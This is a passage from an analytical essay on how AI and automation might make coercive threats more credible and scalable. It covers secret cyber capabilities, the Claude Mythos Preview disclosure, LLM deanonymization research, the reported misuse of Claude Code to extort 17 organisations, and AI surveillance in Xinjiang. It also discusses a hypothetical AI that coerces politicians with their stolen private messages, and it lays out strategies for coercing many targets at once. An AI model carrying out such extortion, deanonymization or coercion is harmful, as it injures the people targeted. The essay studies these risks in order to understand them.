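Automation can also make a threat more believable while the person making it stays in control. Many threats depend on a leader giving an order and other people carrying it out. Suppose a target thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the leader would give the order and a 50 percent chance that subordinates would obey it. Then q_r is 0.3. If machines that always obey replace the subordinates, q_r rises to 0.6. An off switch doesn't weaken this kind of threat, because the leader never claimed to have given up the choice.

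An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, makes much the same argument as Amodei about drones and autocracies, and adds that a regime's most loyal supporters can supervise the drones from a central location. In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, predicted that authoritarian regimes that distrust their people would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". The article also cites research finding that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. That fits the argument, but autocrats could want drones for many other reasons, and buying them doesn't show that anyone has obeyed a threat because of them.

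This benefit seems more useful to a small group than a doomsday machine, because the group can still change its mind. But removing subordinates who might refuse an order also removes people who might notice that the order rests on a mistake, as Petrov did with the false warning.

### Threats that are cheap to carry out

The political scientist Amy Zegart questions whether a coercer needs to limit its own options or send expensive signals. During the Cold War, the United States stationed thousands of troops in Germany as a tripwire. They could not have defeated a Soviet invasion, but their deaths would have drawn their country into the war. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), Zegart argues that such signals may show that a state is willing to start fighting but not that it is willing to continue. Drones put no pilots at risk, and a Reaper drone cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth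 of the price of an F-22 fighter. The public is also more likely to keep supporting a campaign in which few of its own side die. A state can therefore credibly threaten to send drones "all day long".

If a coercer loses very little by fighting (a very low c in Sterbenz and Trager's notation), even a small stake (a small v) is worth fighting for. A target that understands this will expect to be punished even without proof that the coercer can no longer back down.

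Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States between 2015 and 2017. Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports her conclusions that costly threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones can change an adversary's psychology by making punishment more certain and precise. The survey is useful because its participants were experienced officers, but it records their opinions, not how any target responded. Zegart was also writing about next-generation drones still in development, and about states with armed drones facing states without them. She expects targets to develop countermeasures as drones become more common.

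Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues the opposite in her book *Cheap Threats* (2016). If a threat takes almost no sacrifice to make or carry out, even a coercer with little resolve can make it, so the target can't tell from it how far the coercer will go. Chamberlain found that American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent of the time afterwards, when using force required less sacrifice from the United States.

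In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser doubts this evidence because it consists of only 19 cases and three of the Cold War successes are questionable. Counting those three as failures reduces the Cold War success rate to 27 percent, which almost eliminates the difference. He also asks why, if force were cheap, a target would doubt that a coercer would use it. In his view, American force wasn't cheap enough. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the United States to drop some bombs and go home, because a long ground war was still expensive.

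Sechser's objection seems right, and it limits Zegart's argument as well as Chamberlain's. Being able to inflict harm with little sacrifice makes a threat believable only up to that amount of harm. A group with a fleet of drones could believably threaten to kill particular people, but that would not convince a government that the group was willing to fight a long war.

Sterbenz and Trager similarly distinguish between weak and strong targets. When a powerful state threatens a much weaker one, cheap autonomous weapons make the threat credible without troops stationed as a tripwire or a costly mobilisation. When the target can do heavy damage in return, war would still hurt the coercer badly however little its weapons cost, so sending drones to the border is weak evidence that it will fight. The coercer must still show its resolve by risking something it values, such as the lives of its own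 soldiers.

Their argument concerns states, but the same distinction probably applies to a small group. An official or a journalist can seldom retaliate on a scale that would deter the group, so a threat of punishment that is easy to carry out may be believable even if the group has not bound itself to act. A government can retaliate, so the group would have to convince it that there is no hidden off switch. Sterbenz and Trager also expect states with cheap autonomous weapons to make threats over disputes that were previously too minor to fight over. A group that could punish individuals with almost no expense or risk might likewise use threats to control quite ordinary behaviour.

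## Can a secret capability be proved without being lost?

A coercer that has convinced its targets that it is willing to strike must still convince them that it can. The target's estimate of q_r, the chance of harm after refusal, is roughly

q_r = w × k

where w is the chance that the coercer would use its weapon and k is the chance that the weapon exists and would still work when used. Tying one's hands raises only w.

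A state with tanks on a border can easily show that it is able to attack. A small group is more likely to depend on secrets, such as an unknown flaw in the target's software, a hidden store of drones, or access to a minister's messages. Once the target learns of the secret, it can repair the flaw, search for the drones or give the minister a new phone.

### Conceal, claim or demonstrate

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call these secrets clandestine capabilities. Their paper *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) explains that a new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, but a clandestine capability may not. If North Korea understood how the United States was allegedly disabling its missiles before launch, it could fix the weaknesses involved. The owner of such a capability can hide it, but then it deters nobody. The owner can also claim to have it without proof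 and risk disbelief, or demonstrate it and risk losing it.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that hacking suffers from an extreme form of this problem. Governments can parade their nuclear arsenals and lose little, because no defence can reliably stop every missile. Hacking depends on deception, so a threat detailed enough to convince the target also gives it enough information to defeat the attack, while a vague threat looks like a bluff. A "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers, can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

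A demonstration helps the coercer only if the target doubts that it can repair the weakness in time. In the running example, H is still 100, D is 20 and q_c is 0.1, and w is 0.8. If the coercer merely claims to have a weapon and the target puts k at 0.2, then q_r is 0.16, the left side of the compliance condition is 6, and the target refuses. Suppose instead that a demonstration makes the target 90 percent sure that the weapon is real, but the target thinks its repairs have an 80 percent chance of defeating it. Then k is 0.18, the left side is about 4, and the target still refuses. If the repairs have only a 40 percent chance of working, k is 0.54, the left side is about 33, and the target complies.

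Experts disagree about how much hacking this applies to. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) write that cyber weapons rely largely on zero-days, so showing one makes it ineffective. An article in War on the Rocks points out that most cyberattacks don't use zero-days, but argues that the same problem affects any secret technique that takes effort to prepare, including a back door obtained by tricking an employee.

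Some threats avoid this problem because the damage itself proves the capability. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Gartzke and Lindsay note that this can work when the ransom is less than the cost of investigating or reinstalling the system. Shulman's slow disease with a withheld cure works the same way, but the demand is far larger. Companies may also give in to a coercer that has already hurt them. After North Korea's cyberattack on Sony in 2014, the company made a series of costly decisions to avoid further harm.

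Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) observe in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* that leaders turn to hacking, as they do to sanctions and bombing, partly because they lack better tools. According to Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, a later essay by Erica Lonergan examines why many American practitioners remain optimistic about cyber coercion even though academic research has found serious limits to it.

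### What each kind of proof gives away

A limited demonstration shows that the capability worked at least once, against a target the coercer chose. In exchange, the coercer loses surprise and perhaps the method. The AI in Shulman's scenario could prove its access by quoting private messages from a politician's phone, but the politician would then stop using that phone. Lonergan and Poznansky add that a state that uses its access to coerce may lose a source of intelligence.

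A coercer can reduce the loss by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that reveals its missiles' range and precision but keeps the technical data secret. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. According to Green and Long, the Americans let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked but fed it false details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. But a small group would struggle to get the kind of help the Americans had from French intelligence, which had obtained a dossier on what Soviet spies were looking for.

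A coercer can reveal some of its secret capabilities to make the rest believable. The target learns how good those are, and can guess at the others if it thinks the sample is fair. But the coercer loses the capabilities it reveals, along with any similar ones the target finds by looking for them. Green and Long give an example from 1983, when the United States revealed intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union. By contrast, the United States hid CANOPY WING, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet military command, because it was hard to replace and easy to counter.

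Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to signal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure may even harm the rival, by provoking it into spending money on defences against a capability it only partly understands.

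A coercer that relies on its reputation gives up little when it makes a threat, because it has already used the capability. The target learns what the coercer could once do, but the target may have closed that route since. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrent benefit from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, though it wanted neither. According to the journal introduction *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has since acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. A state can build a reputation through such acknowledgements without describing its methods.

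A new group has no reputation, and it can gain one only through acts that make people start looking for it. It may also be unsure that its own weapon will work. Holmes warns that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail when its owner uses it, and a target can realise this too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to prove a secret capability without threatening anyone. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

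Unlike a coercer, Anthropic wanted the flaws repaired, but it too had to persuade outsiders while keeping most of the evidence secret. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99 percent of the flaws remained unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. They conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

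Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from documents. Nobody can practically work out a document from its hash, and any change to the document produces a different hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. When it does, anyone can check that the document is the one the company had in April. Until then, the hash proves only that some document exists. This suits a company that is waiting for repairs, but it would be of little use to a coercer, because publishing the document would reveal the flaw.

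Carlini and colleagues also reported that professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave 89 percent of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had. If the rest were as accurate, Anthropic would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic hired the reviewers and sent them the bugs it considered most severe, so the sample may not have been representative.

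Many outsiders were unsure what to believe. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed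 against well-defended systems.

By June there was enough public evidence for a broader review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI explained that some of the disagreement arose because testers had used two versions of the model, the earlier one much weaker, and because several benchmarks were too easy to separate the strongest models.

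Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded flaws rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools.

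So two months of public evidence established a real jump in exploiting flaws, but the gain in finding them remained uncertain. A target facing a deadline would have less evidence. Anthropic could also let a government institute and some of the world's largest companies examine its model. A criminal group could hardly arrange such a test, though a government that wanted to threaten people could do so more easily.

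### More secrets to spend

AI could ease the dilemma by making each secret replaceable. Someone with a single flaw loses everything by showing it, but someone with an AI that keeps finding flaws can afford to show a few. If a coercer has n flaws and reveals m of them, and the alarmed target then repairs a share r of the others, the coercer keeps

(n − m) × (1 − r)

If a group knows of 100 flaws and reveals three, it keeps about 78 when the target finds and repairs a fifth of the rest (r = 0.2), and about five when r is 0.95. A target repairs a flaw it learns of, but if it learns that the group has an AI able to find thousands, it has reason to search everything it owns. If the target has similar AI to search with, r may be high.

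The advantage may also be short-lived. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A coercer with a similarly short lead would have to use it before others caught up, and its targets might know this and stall.

### Cheap fakes

AI also makes false evidence easier to produce. Someone with no weapon can fake a video of one, a convincing technical report or a recording of a hostage. Such fakes weaken genuine threats because, as Gartzke and Lindsay note, bluffing leads targets to doubt true claims.

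Suppose one threat in ten is genuine, and a genuine coercer is 50 times as likely as a hoaxer to have a certain kind of video. A target that receives such a video should put the chance that the threat is real at about 85 percent. If AI lets every hoaxer make an equally good video, the video no longer helps distinguish them, and the chance falls back to 10 percent. If hoaxes also become ten times as common, there are 90 for every genuine threat, and the chance falls to about 1 percent. A target that gave in to all 91 demands at 20 units each would pay 1,820 units, far more than the single harm of 100 it would prevent.

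A 1 percent chance of a massacre is still worth investigating, but police can search or evacuate a building without conceding anything to whoever made the threat. Evidence can also be useful even when forgery is possible. Leiken and Park (2025) point out in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court* that evidence has always been forgeable and that courts have developed their procedures over centuries to account for this. Similarly, a government can compare a threat with what its intelligence agencies know. An official who receives a faked video at home has fewer ways to check it and may give in to a small demand, so cheap fakes could help coercers who have no capability at all.

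A coercer with a real weapon would need proof that hoaxers can't fake. It could reveal more about the weapon, at the risk of losing it, or it could hurt someone first. Hurting someone would make the weapon believable, but targets might then have less trust in a promise to spare those who comply.

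## Can a few people threaten many at once?

Threatening many people at once involves four tasks for each target: finding out what they value, sending them a demand, gaining the ability to harm something they value, and carrying out the harm if they refuse.

AI saves the most labour on finding out what people value and on reaching them, because both tasks are mostly reading and writing. How much it saves on the rest of the work depends on the harm threatened. A blackmailer who has stolen a company's files only has to keep a copy and be ready to publish it, but someone who threatens to shoot a minister needs a weapon within range and a way past the guards.

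Suppose threatening one official takes 50 hours of research and correspondence and another 50 hours of physical preparation. If AI did all the research and correspondence, the same people could threaten twice as many officials. If the harm were digital and AI could do 99 of the 100 hours of work, they could threaten a hundred times as many.

### Finding the targets

Researching individuals has already become much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so the right answers were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent then searched the web for the person described. It correctly identified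 226 of the 338 (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to guess in the other cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so researching a million people this way would cost a few million dollars.

A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, and Lermen and colleagues argue that AI mainly reduces the cost of such work. They also warn that the profiles they tested were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because the test profiles belonged to people who had linked to their LinkedIn page and so were not trying hard to hide. The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users, identifying between 25 and 52 percent of them. The researchers checked its matches themselves and judged that it had also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts.

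For larger numbers of accounts, the researchers built a system that shortlists possible matches and has a language model reason about the best ones. They set it to be cautious enough that 99 percent of its answers were correct. It then linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. But it matched only 2.8 percent of users across Reddit's film communities.

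These results matter most for a coercer that wants to silence anonymous critics. A group threatening ministers already knows their names, but it would still have to learn what each minister fears losing, which the study did not test. Mistakes also matter more in a threat than in a search. If one identification in ten is wrong, one threat in ten goes to someone who didn't write the posts, while the real author receives no threat and keeps writing.

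### One criminal, seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid.

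The AI helped with every part of the threat. It broke into networks, sorted the stolen files and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. It then wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's financial figures, number of employees and the regulations that a leak might breach. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, usually with a deadline of two or three days. The AI also drew up plans for extorting individuals whose details appeared in the files. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a criminal team.

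Later cases involved more victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A break-in at another software company exposed data from thousands of its customers. Across the cyber operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

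It is much less clear how often such threats succeed. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the 17 organisations paid. It reports that a Russian-speaking criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim, through either a ransom or a sale, but reports no payment. One attacker claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had extorted, but these were rewards for reporting security flaws.

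Tailoring a demand to the victim could make payment more likely, but it does little to assure the victim that paying will prevent the harm. A simulated ransom note that Anthropic published, based on the 2025 case, promises to destroy the data after payment. The victim can't check that no copy remains, so q_c, the chance of harm after compliance, may stay high however well the AI sets the price. A group that wanted to govern people would also need them to keep obeying, whereas a ransom is a single payment.

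### Ten punishments for a hundred targets

An extortionist can publish a hundred victims' files almost as easily as one victim's, but a coercer who relies on physical harm may be able to punish only a few of the people they threaten.

Suppose a coercer makes the same demand of 100 targets but can punish only ten. The harm from punishment, H, is 100, and the loss from meeting the demand, D, is 20. For simplicity, assume the coercer always spares those who comply, so q_c is zero. If all 100 refuse, each has a 10 percent chance of being punished and an expected loss of 10. Each would lose 20 by complying, so they are better off refusing. But if everyone else complies, a target who refuses is certain to be punished and lose 100, so that target is better off complying.

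When R targets refuse, and R is at least ten, each refuser expects to lose

(10 ÷ R) × 100

This equals 20 when R is 50, which is the tipping point.

| Targets refusing | Chance that each is punished | Expected loss from refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | Refuse |
| 50 | 20% | 20 | No difference |
| 25 | 40% | 40 | Comply |
| 10 or fewer | 100% | 100 | Comply |

Universal refusal and universal obedience are therefore both stable. If the targets start out refusing, the coercer could get them to obey by becoming able to punish more than 20 of them or by raising the harm above 200.

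The crime policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer described a solution that takes fewer resources in "The Dynamics of Deterrence", a 2009 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kleiman explains the idea in a blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), using two people called Al and Bob. Each can obey a rule, which costs $10, or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each loses $7.50 on average, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. The authorities then announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al now knows he will be punished if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too, and the authorities don't have to punish anyone.

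The same reasoning applies to the 100 targets. The coercer publishes a numbered list and promises to punish the first ten people on it who refuse. Numbers 1 to 10 are certain to be punished if they refuse, so they comply. Number 11 can predict this and see that refusing would put him or her among the first ten refusers, so number 11 complies too. The same logic applies to each person down the list. In theory, the coercer controls all 100 without punishing anyone.

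Real people may not reason this far ahead, but they can learn from experience. The report *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) imagines 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day, so if everyone parks illegally, the average penalty is only $3. But if the attendant always starts at the front, the drivers there get a ticket every day and eventually start paying to park. The attendant then reaches cars further back, until nobody parks illegally. Kleiman suggests posting a notice to speed this up. If 90 percent of the drivers believed it, the attendant could ticket the other 100.

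Kleiman later simulated people who learn in this way, and samil's online *Crime - punishment simulator* recreates his simulation. In it, a probation officer can punish at most eight people a week. Each person on probation becomes more likely to break the rules after getting away with it, and less likely after being punished. In his post, Kleiman says officials can get the same effect as having more punishments available by concentrating on a few offenders until they behave, then moving on to others.

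Kleiman cites the HOPE probation programme and a drug crackdown in High Point as evidence that this can work in practice. There is similar evidence from economic sanctions. Olson (2026) discusses research by Keith Preble and Bryan Early on the US Treasury office that enforces them, and argues that punishing a few high-profile firms deters more per case than pursuing many small ones. But the enforcers in these examples are governments, which have courts and police and can keep punishing people for years.

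### How the targets can break the chain

Kleiman's attendant can write another 100 tickets the next day, but a small group might have only ten drones, or ten secrets that it can use once each. If the first ten people on its list of 100 refuse and suffer the harm, the other ninety have nothing more to fear from it. The first ten would still be better off complying if they cared only about themselves, but some people would rather suffer than obey.

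Each person who refuses regardless of the consequences uses up one of the ten punishments. If one target in five is this stubborn, and the stubborn targets are spread evenly through the list, the tenth is number 50, and everyone after that can refuse safely. Someone who never received the demand, or took it for a hoax, also uses up a punishment.

Good profiling could help the coercer avoid this. If it knew which 20 targets were stubborn, it could put them at the end of the list. The other 80 would comply, and the coercer would use its ten punishments on half of the stubborn ones. This may be the most useful result a coercer with limited force could get from using AI to research individuals, but predicting who will stand firm under threat is much harder than finding their public profiles.

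Publishing the order also helps anyone who wants to protect the targets. If the coercer might strike any of the 100, the police have to guard them all. With a published list, they can start with the first ten. If guards reduced the chance of a successful attack on each of the ten to below 20 percent, all ten would do better by refusing.

Targets can also share their losses. If one person refuses and loses 100, and all 100 targets split that loss, each loses 1, compared with 20 for complying. If everyone refuses and the coercer punishes ten people, the total loss is 1,000, or 10 each, which is still half of what each would lose by complying. Being first on the list is then no worse than being last, so the published order no longer gives anyone a reason to comply.

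Compensation works best for losses that money can repair, such as a ruined business or a lost salary. It can't help an official who has been killed. The first targets must also trust the others to pay them afterwards. A coercer could respond by asking for less. If D were 5, each person would lose 10 under joint refusal, even with perfect sharing, so everyone would do better by complying.

Kleiman recognised that coordinated refusal could defeat an enforcer with limited capacity. If all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, the attendant could not cope. He thought this unlikely because offenders rarely organise openly. His reasoning seems right for commuters, but officials in a ministry or officers in an army already know one another and have ways to communicate, so a coercer would find it harder to stop them from coordinating.

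### Calls to Iranian commanders

The clearest recent case of threats against many individual officials comes from a state. On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran and killed several of its top commanders. According to *Israeli warning call to top Iranian general*, a Washington Post report by Strobel, Mekhennet and Torbati, Persian-speaking Israeli operatives began calling senior Iranian officials the same day, warning them that they would die too unless they stopped supporting the regime. One person familiar with the operation estimated that the operatives contacted more than 20 officials. Some received a letter under the door, and the Israelis reached others through their spouses.

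The newspaper obtained a recording of one call. The caller gave a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps 12 hours to escape with his wife and child and to make a video disowning the government. The caller named three senior men and said Israel had killed them two hours earlier. One of the three, Ali Shamkhani, had survived, according to Iranian media.

The general asked how to send the video, but it is unclear whether he ever made one. One person familiar with the operation believed the general was still alive and in Iran. Western security officials told the newspaper they had seen no sign of defections among high-ranking officers.

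The compliance condition suggests why the general might have refused even if he believed the caller. His government could have punished him as a traitor for disowning it on video during a war, so D might have been almost as large as H. He also had little reason to trust an enemy intelligence service to spare him if he complied.

The calls may have done more to deter people from taking new jobs. One aim was to make it harder for Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, to replace the commanders Israel had killed. The campaign reminded officials that Israel had killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and then his likely successor. This works somewhat like Kleiman's published order, because whoever accepts the vacant post knows he moves to the top of the list. A person familiar with the operation told the Post that the more serious candidates were refusing promotion.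 If true, this fits the view that deterrence is easier than compellence, since an official can turn down a job without publicly betraying anyone. But the source was on the side making the threats and had an interest in describing them as successful.

Israel made many more calls during its next war with Iran, in 2026. Mossad, its foreign intelligence agency, made hundreds, according to JNS's *Mossad is calling senior Iranian commanders and pressuring them to stand aside*. The callers warned commanders and their families by name, according to i24NEWS's *'We know everything about you'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. They asked the commanders to stand aside if unrest broke out. This was easier than making a video, because a commander could agree privately and do nothing until an uprising came.

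Israeli officials do not seem to have expected most of the commanders they were calling to hold back their forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel urges Iranians to revolt but privately assesses they’ll be ‘slaughtered’* (2026) cites a State Department document in which they told American diplomats that protesters would "get slaughtered". Recorded Future (2026) also reports that the Iranian government survived the military and economic pressure of January to June 2026. Some calls may still have worked, since some commanders may have quietly decided not to fight protesters and never had to act on that decision.

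The reports describe human agents making the calls. AI could make thousands of similar calls in fluent Persian, but the calls were probably the cheapest part of the operation. Israel had spent decades building the means to kill Iranian leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and by late March its military counted more than 250 senior officials killed in the new war. In interviews with ProPublica about the 2025 strikes, ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials described agents inside Iran whose information allowed aircraft to hit the bedrooms of scientists and commanders. A small group could copy the calls much more easily than it could copy the agents and the aircraft.

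Even with all of this, Israel could not easily tell which commanders had agreed to stand aside. A video disowning the government is easy to check, but until protests begin, no one else can see whether a commander has privately decided not to shoot at protesters.

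## Can AI check whether the threatened obey?

Some demands are easy to check without AI. A coercer who tells a minister to resign or a company to halt an operation can read about the result in the news. It is much harder to check whether a general is loyal, an official is making an effort or officers have stopped plotting. An official under orders to prosecute the coercer's opponents can mislay files and choose weak charges, and an official who was trying to obey but was incompetent would leave much the same record.

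Demands also differ in how long the coercer has to watch. A resignation happens once, but a ban on plotting applies every day, and the coercer may miss the one conversation that matters. When the conduct is hidden, it may therefore be harder to confirm that people have refrained from something than that they have done it, though deterrence may be easier than compellence in other ways.

A coercer could replace a demand that is hard to check, such as loyalty, with one that is easy to check, such as a public oath or a monthly quota of arrests. But frightened people will swear oaths and make arrests whether or not they are loyal, so the coercer learns little about their loyalty.

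In the scenarios, AI would directly check whether people obey the hidden demands by reading messages, listening to calls and picking out patterns that suggest disobedience. It would have to infer what people are doing or intend to do, and some of its inferences would be wrong.

### A million people and a 1 percent error rate

Suppose a system watches 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 disobey. It flags 99 percent of those who disobey and 1 percent of those who obey. That is 990 people who disobeyed and 9,990 who obeyed, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags have disobeyed.

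That share depends on how common disobedience is. If 100,000 people disobeyed, the same system would correctly flag 99,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,000 obedient people, so 92 percent of its flags would be right. When a threat works, few people disobey, so most flags are mistakes.

A small group can punish only a limited number of people, and false flags make it waste some of those punishments on people who obeyed. Suppose the group can punish 1,000 people. If it knew who had disobeyed, it could punish them all. If it has to choose at random from the 10,980 people flagged, each of them has about a 9 percent chance of being punished. In the running example, punishment does harm H = 100 and obeying means losing D = 20. Someone who disobeys then expects to lose only about 9, which is better than losing 20 by obeying.

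A coercer with unlimited means could punish everyone the system flagged. After a single check, an obedient person would have only a 1 percent chance of punishment, so obeying would still be much safer than disobeying. But surveillance repeats. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system flags an obedient person at least once in n checks is

1 − 0.99^n

Over 100 checks, the chance that a person who complies is flagged at least once is 63 percent. If every flag brings punishment, q_c, the chance of harm after compliance, is then 0.63. Even if q_r, the chance of harm after refusal, is close to 1, the left side of the compliance condition falls from 98 after one check to about 37 after 100. After 161 checks, or less than six months of daily checks, it drops below 20 and the person no longer has a reason to obey.

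Real errors are rarely independent, because whatever made a person look suspicious once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, the system flags the same 9,990 obedient people every time and never flags the others. Those 9,990 gain nothing by obeying, so they would have reason to resist. The other obedient people are as safe after 100 checks as after one, so the coercer could still control most people.

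### Who does the second check?

A second check can remove most of the false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and the coercer punishes only people who fail both. The second check would confirm 980 of the 990 correct flags but only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones. A single check could do about as well if it wrongly flagged one obedient person in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

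| System watching 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of them disobedient | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Chance of flagging an obedient person in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 63% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 500 | 9,990 | 5% | 63% |
| Two independent checks, each with the first system's error rates | 980 | 100 | 91% | 1% |
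| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% | 1% |

The second row matters because people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Plotters can meet in person and leave their phones at home, so a system that does well on careless people may miss half of the careful ones.

A second AI that reads the same messages as the first may well repeat its mistakes. A human investigator who visits the person can learn something new, but at two hours per flag, checking all 10,980 flags once would take about 2,700 people a full working day. Eight people could check them all in a day if each flag took 20 seconds.

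The shorter figure comes from the Israeli military's use of Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Lavender with five other AI systems that police, armies and city governments have used. Lavender had an error margin of 10 percent. The military said that analysts verified whether each target met the criteria in international law and its own directives. But investigative reports cited in the paper describe analysts who spent only 20 seconds on each target, confirming that the target was male, because they had to meet performance standards. That check could not detect when the system had mistaken a male civilian for a militant. Lavender selected people to attack rather than checking whether they obeyed, but a coercer with thousands of flags to review would also be tempted to hurry.

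### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has tried to watch a whole population in Xinjiang, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes one of its main tools, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, ID cards and vehicles, and alerted officials when it detected something unusual. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officials used and had a German security company reverse-engineer it.

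The app treated much lawful behaviour as suspicious, including avoiding the front door, rarely socialising with neighbours and using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. The platform also flagged people who used more electricity than "normal". Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to investigate.

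The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. After checking the names, officials criminally detained 706 people, sent 15,683 to "education and training" and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, explains that "education" was the official term for internment in camps.

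So officials did make a second check, but they cleared almost nobody. Excluding the 5,508, they detained, interned or put under surveillance about 98 percent of the people flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* likewise concluded that officials judged almost everyone the algorithms identified to be worthy of detention or internment.

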